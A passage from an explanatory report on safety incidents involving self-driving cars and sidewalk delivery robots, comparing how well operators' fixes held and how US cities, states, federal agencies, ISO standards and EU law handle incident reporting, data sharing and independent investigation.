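The warnings could not have predicted this crash, in which a human driver threw someone in front of the car and the car's software then misunderstood what it had hit. Tracking blocked fire engines would not have revealed either risk. Cruise also could not have relied on such a crash appearing in its own statistics first. The company estimated in its recall that a similar crash might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles, and it had driven about 5 million without a human at the wheel. At that rate, the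 chance of seeing at least one by then was between 5% and 39%.

The reports did show a wider weakness in how the cars behaved when the software could not interpret a situation. They often did the wrong thing, either stopping in the way or moving when they should have stopped. A reviewer who rated the fire hose incident by its potential severity might have asked what else a car could drive over without recognising it, and the answer includes a person lying in the road. An engineer could then have searched the logs for every case in which a car moved after touching something, and simulated what a car would do with a person underneath.

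This is easier to see now than it was in 2022, and the same reports would have supported many other worries that never came true. Still, they were a good reason to test how the cars behaved after something had gone wrong before allowing more cars on the streets. Shiroma's request for more information was reasonable given what the commission knew in August.

### Which changes held?

None of these cases offers clear public proof that a fix lasted. Waymo's comes closest and also offers the clearest proof that a fix failed, because Austin's buses carry cameras that don't belong to Waymo. Starship, Serve and Coco may have solved their problems completely or hardly at all, but mostly only the companies themselves have the records needed to check.

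| Change | What could still cause the same harm | Who outside the company counts repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Starship: more room on the map | Robots that stop elsewhere on the sidewalk | Nobody |
| Serve, Los Angeles: better navigation | Sudden stops in front of a scooter | Nobody |
| Serve, Chicago: slower near shelters | Glass in other places | The city, if someone reports it |
| Coco: rule and training | A supervisor who forgets, or a robot that misses the glass | The city, if someone reports it |
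| Waymo: software update | A wrong answer from a remote assistant | School districts |
| Cruise: staying still after a collision | Other misjudged situations | Nobody, since the service ended |

The fixes that look weakest each addressed one cause of the harm but not another. Waymo updated its software, but a person then gave a car the wrong answer. Coco retrained its supervisors but announced no change to the robots' ability to detect glass. Before releasing a fix, an operator could list every way the same harm might recur, including those that involve its own staff, and check that the fix addresses each one.

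Limits on where or when the machines could drive were more dependable while they lasted. Pittsburgh's robots could not block a ramp during the four-day pause, whatever had caused the problem. Keeping Waymo's cars away from school buses during loading would have prevented the January violations, both those caused by the software and the one caused by a remote assistant. The company would also have lost a few hours of business each school day, and it judged that its update had made the limit unnecessary before anyone outside the company had measured whether the update worked.

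## What must operators report, and who can see patterns across companies?

Outsiders need to see companies' records to check a fix or notice that two companies have the same fault. In the United States, cities and states decide what operators of sidewalk robots must report, and most require a report only after someone is hurt or something breaks. In the invented case of the blocked kerb ramp, nothing touched the woman in the wheelchair, so the operator would probably not have had to report it in Chicago, Pennsylvania, Washington DC or Los Angeles.

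### Four sets of local rules

| Place | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Injuries | None announced | Two city departments | Not routinely |
| Pennsylvania | Injury, death or property damage | 24 hours after the accident | State transport department and local police | The law does not require it |
| Washington DC | Injuries, damage, collisions, theft, vandalism and hacking, plus deliveries, distances and routes | Set by the transport department | City transport department | The law forbids disclosure |
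| Los Angeles | Collisions, theft, vandalism and hacking, plus deliveries, distances and routes | None stated | City transport department | Data on individual robots are confidential |

The public descriptions of these rules do not mention any duty for companies to report near misses or overrides, or to hand over the complaints they receive. Residents can, however, complain directly to the authorities.

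Chicago's council approved its delivery robot pilot in 2022 and left the permit terms to two city departments (City of Chicago, *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*, 2022). One of those departments told CBS News that the terms require companies to report injuries. Companies have also reported other events, including three Serve robots that were "flipped" in December 2025, according to city records cited by GovTech. Josh Robertson's petition asks the city to publish its safety and accessibility findings and discuss them at a public hearing. The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the council acts, so the council could ask for the full records before it votes.

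Pennsylvania has the clearest deadline. Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Powers of department* (2025) lets the state's transport department, PennDOT, require a report "within 24 hours of the accident". The 24 hours start at the accident, which is a problem if the robot does not register it. Li Gordon-Washington needed half a day of phone calls to report a bump in Philadelphia. If she had waited until the next evening to start, the company could have missed the deadline before it knew anything had happened. A fairer rule would start the 24 hours when the company learns of the accident and require the company to be easy to reach.

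PennDOT can suspend a company that breaks the reporting rules and revoke its authorisation if its robots cannot operate safely, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The department must publish its list of authorised companies and any orders it issues, but the statute does not require it to publish accident reports.

Pennsylvania asks for more from self-driving cars. PennDOT's *Highly Automated Vehicle Accident Reporting Guidelines* (2024) call for a first report within six hours, including whether the automated system was driving, and a fuller one within 24. These guidelines do not apply to sidewalk robots, because state law treats the robots as pedestrians, as PennDOT (2024) explains in its answers on the car law. The robots may weigh up to 550 pounds (250 kg) without cargo and travel at up to 12 miles an hour (19 km/h) on sidewalks, according to PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal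 Delivery Device*. After the first 180 days, a company may normally replace the employee walking near the robot with a remote supervisor who can override it. A report on a robot accident should therefore also record who or what was in control.

Washington and Los Angeles collect data on exposure, or how much the robots operate, which the other two apparently do not. District of Columbia Code's *Reporting requirements* (2023) lists seven items, including the number of deliveries by each robot and the distance and route of each delivery. With these, officials could calculate collisions per kilometre for every company in the city, but nobody else can, because the same law bars the city transport department (DDOT) from giving the records to third parties, even in response to a freedom of information request. DDOT's web page *Personal Delivery Devices* adds a duty to report property damage and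 injuries, including injuries to animals.

Washington also lets companies expand their robot fleets if they meet their permit terms. Serve and Coco received permits in July 2026, according to DDOT's *District Department of Transportation Issues Two Additional Permits for Personal Delivery Devices* (2026). For the first three months, each company could run at most 25 robots, in zones of up to one square mile. This is a sensible form of staged release, but a clean record over three months proves little about rare harm. If the 25 robots each drove 20 km a day, like those in the invented fleet, they would cover 45,000 km in 90 days. By the rule of three, no injuries over that distance would still be consistent with one every 15,000 km. At that rate, a fleet of 100 would injure someone about once a week. Tying expansion to compliance also gives a company a reason to keep borderline events out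 of its reports.

The Los Angeles Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) repeats Washington's seven items almost word for word but does more for people who want to complain. Each robot must carry a phone number, an email address and a tactile sign with Braille. Companies must also close the requests that residents send through the city's 311 system, and the city can refuse to expand the fleets of companies that ignore them. The Los Angeles Municipal Code also allows the city to shrink a company's fleet or revoke its permit for breaking the rules. Residents of one Chicago ward learned that a closed request does not always mean the problem was solved, so officials would need to check a sample of closed requests.

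The Los Angeles rules forbid robots from waiting on kerb ramps, so the robot in the invented example would have broken them. But the city would have heard about it only if the woman had complained. The department could instead ask each company for a monthly count of stops on ramps, which software can calculate from position data. The department's list of reportable items is open-ended, so this might not need a new rule.

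Those rules are now fairly old. According to a motion before the Los Angeles City Council (2025), they still inform the current framework, which dates from a 2023 ordinance. The council's *Transportation Committee Report* (2025) says the motion also noted that the city had not reassessed the programme's results since then. The committee recommended a review of permits, deployment and enforcement. LAist reports that the council in neighbouring Glendale asked staff for two proposals, one to regulate the robots and one to pause them.

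### The federal gap

No US federal agency seems to collect reports about sidewalk robots. The Consumer Product Safety Commission suggested that the Inquirer try NHTSA, the road safety agency. NHTSA said a slow robot that travels mostly on sidewalks is not legally a motor vehicle, and referred concerns to state and local authorities.

The gap mainly affects passers-by, such as a pedestrian tripped by a delivery robot, who is neither the robot's buyer nor its owner's employee. The consumer product agency covers robots that people buy for their homes, such as vacuum cleaners. Employers must tell the workplace safety agency within eight hours if a worker dies in an accident at work, and within 24 hours if one is admitted to hospital.

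A federal reporting duty for robots could resemble the one for self-driving cars. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. It publishes the data, although companies can ask it to withhold some details as confidential. Aidan Carickhoff, a personal injury lawyer, told the Inquirer that the federal government could gather robot reports from the states. That would be cheaper than a new reporting system, but the reports would still differ in all the ways shown in the table above. Washington's ban on disclosure might also stop the city from taking part.

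### What ISO 31101 asks of operators

An operator can commit itself to more than the law requires by adopting ISO 31101:2023, a voluntary standard for organisations that use robots to serve people in places such as airports, hospitals and restaurants. It covers how the service is run, while a separate standard, ISO 13482, covers the design of some of the robots. Several organisations can meet the requirements together, provided that no task is left uncovered. This suits a restaurant that rents its robots from one firm and relies on another for maintenance.

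The final draft, ISO's *Robotics — Application services provided by service robots — Safety management systems requirements* (2023), follows a cycle called plan-do-check-act. For the blocked ramps, the invented operator might apply it like this:

- **Plan:** set a safety objective, such as "waiting robots leave kerb ramps free", and decide how to meet it.
- **Do:** carry out the plan by choosing waiting points and instructing the people who edit maps.
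- **Check:** count stops on ramps and compare them with the objective.
- **Act:** correct the map and the instructions, then begin again.

The draft's table of contents lists clauses on planning changes, managing hazardous events, internal audits and corrective action, and an annex with examples of hazards and their causes. ISO sells the full text, so a resident who hears that an operator follows the standard would have to pay to look up how soon the operator must investigate a hazardous event or whether a near miss counts as one.

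Robot makers can also pool the safety information that the standard expects operators to send them. If 50 hospitals use the same robot, its maker may notice a fault that no single hospital could. This works less well when a company builds and runs its own robots, as Serve does, because the information never leaves the company.

### What European law adds

European product law places most of its duties on manufacturers. Three regulations deal with complaints, changes or monitoring after sale, and they cover different robots.

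The **General Product Safety Regulation** has applied to consumer products since 13 December 2024. Manufacturers must offer people a way to complain, investigate complaints that a product is dangerous, and keep an internal register of them. These complaint duties cover few robots, because they do not apply to products that have their own EU safety law, as machines and most electrical appliances do. The duty to report accidents does cover such products, so the maker of a robot lawnmower must notify the authorities without undue delay if the mower kills or seriously injures someone. It is doubtful whether a sidewalk delivery robot counts as a consumer product, since a company operates it and the customer only opens the lid.

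The **Machinery Regulation** replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers most delivery robots, commercial cleaning robots and robots that carry goods through hospitals, but generally not household appliances. Manufacturers must investigate complaints where the risks justify it and keep a register "if necessary", which leaves them a lot of discretion.

The regulation is stricter about changes. A *substantial modification* is a physical or digital change, made after the machine is on the market, that meets three conditions:

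1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
3. It calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the part of the machine it affects. If a restaurant chain buys robots and installs another firm's software to double their speed, and the robots then need a new protective stop, the chain has probably become a manufacturer in law. The faulty map in the invented fleet stranded a woman in the road, but it would not count as a substantial modification because it required no new guard or protective device. An operator that applied change control only to substantial modifications would have released the map without checking it.

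The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 if someone has died. Organisations that use the systems must tell the provider about serious incidents. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope and left the Commission to add AI requirements to machinery law.

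An ordinary delivery robot should therefore get most of its AI safety rules through the Machinery Regulation. The Act's monitoring duties could still apply to a surgical robot, because it is a medical device, or to a reception robot designed to infer visitors' emotions. Near misses do not count as serious incidents, but a provider could include them and overrides in its monitoring plan.

### What companies could learn from each other

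A company that learns only from its own robots gets no warning from other companies' accidents. In Chicago, a Coco robot broke a bus shelter two days after a Serve robot broke a different one. If the city had required reports within 24 hours, as Pennsylvania does, and passed each one to the other permit holders, Coco would probably have received an official warning the day before its own crash. A monthly report would have come too late. Coco may well have seen the video of Serve's crash, but a report could have included the robot's speed and what its sensors detected.

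The benefit grows with the number of companies. Suppose five operators each have a fleet like the invented one, and all their robots share a weakness that causes one collision per 200,000 km. Each fleet drives 2,000 km a day, so each has a collision every 100 days on average. Fixing the weakness takes ten days.

| | Each company waits for its own collision | The first collision warns everyone |
|---|---|---|
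| First collisions | 5 | 1 |
| Expected further collisions during the fix | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 |
| Total | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The figure of four avoided collisions assumes that every company has the weakness and acts on the warning. Companies with different sensors may decide, sometimes wrongly, that the problem does not affect them.

Some systems already pool reports across companies. Chicago's 311 category puts complaints about both companies in one system, so the city can see when a corner is too narrow for any company's robots. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, has an entry on Coco's shelter crash that lists Serve's as a similar incident. Entries like this one rely on press reports, so they are useful for learning about broken glass that someone filmed, but a ramp that robots block every morning is unlikely to appear.

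Airlines have gone much further. Since 2007, a US Federal Aviation Administration programme has combined flight data and safety reports from many airlines. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, holds and analyses the data. An airline can compare itself with the whole industry but can't look up a named competitor. Robot operators could copy this arrangement, and a city could require them to take part as a condition of the permit.

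### Why companies hold back

Shared records can make the company that reports most honestly look the most dangerous. Suppose two operators each have 40 near contacts and two injuries in 100,000 km. One reports everything and the other reports only its injuries. The database will show 42 events for the first company and two for the second, and a newspaper could truthfully write that the first reported 21 times as many. Cities can reduce this problem by comparing companies only on events that are hard to hide, such as injuries, and using near misses to learn about hazards.

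Differences in robots' weight and speed also distort comparisons. Pennsylvania's limits allow a robot 5.5 times as heavy and 2.4 times as fast on the sidewalk as the 2021 Los Angeles rules do, which gives it about 32 times the kinetic energy. A report of "contact with pedestrian" could therefore describe a nudge in one place and a broken leg in the other. A shared record needs the robot's weight and speed as well as the type of event.

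Removing company names does little to hide each company's figures when there are only two companies. If Chicago published a combined total for Serve and Coco, each could subtract its own count to get the other's. Secrecy also has drawbacks, since Washington's ban on disclosure protects every company, including one with a poor record. A city could publish each named company's injury count and distance driven, and keep routes and software details confidential.

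The people in the records also need protection. Delivery routes show where customers live. A record such as "Wheelchair user, north-east ramp, 17:42" might identify the woman in the invented case to anyone who knows the neighbourhood. In the public version, "wheelchair user, kerb ramp, May" is enough to show a pattern. Los Angeles lets police see data on individual robots only when the law requires it, for instance under a court order.

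Liability may be the hardest obstacle, because a frank report of a near miss could become evidence that the company knew about a danger before someone was injured. European companies have a further reason for caution because a new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case. Aviation's confidential reporting system protects individual pilots, but a company that shares its records would need a different kind of protection. Lawmakers could bar courts from using the shared copy but leave the original logs open to claimants, so that injured people would lose nothing they have now.

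### Independent investigators and the "ethical black box"

Pooled reports show that a problem keeps recurring, but someone still has to find the cause. Companies mostly investigate themselves. An alternative is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes but cannot enforce them. Courts may not use the board's reports as evidence in claims for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold information. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving road vehicles without assigning blame. Neither country has a comparable body dedicated to sidewalk robots.

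Investigators also need data they can trust. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), roboticist Alan Winfield and computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. It would continuously record the robot's sensor data, decisions and actions, with the time of each. An outside investigator could use this record to settle disputes like the one between Mark Chaney and Serve.

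Apart from video, the storage would cost little. A robot that saves 1 kilobyte ten times a second produces 360 megabytes in a ten-hour day, and a month of that fits on a cheap memory card. The five cameras on each of Coco's robots, at a modest 2 megabits a second per camera, would fill 45 gigabytes in the same ten hours. To save space, the recorder could keep video only from the minutes around a stop, an override or a contact, which would also be better for the privacy of passers-by.

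The Machinery Regulation requires machines to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Some systems whose behaviour evolves with use must also keep data on their safety decisions for a year. Authorities can ask for these records to check that a machine complies with the law, but the regulation doesn't give an injured pedestrian the right to do so.

A recorder stores only what the robot's sensors detect, so investigators still need witnesses and footage from other people's cameras. They also need to know that nobody has edited the log. The company could send a short digital fingerprint of each day's log to an outside body, which could later detect any change without having stored the log itself.

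No city has the resources to investigate every blocked ramp this way. A small team could investigate the few events each year that could have caused the most harm, whether or not anyone was hurt, and any hazard that appears in reports from two companies. Serve's and Coco's shelter crashes would have met both criteria.
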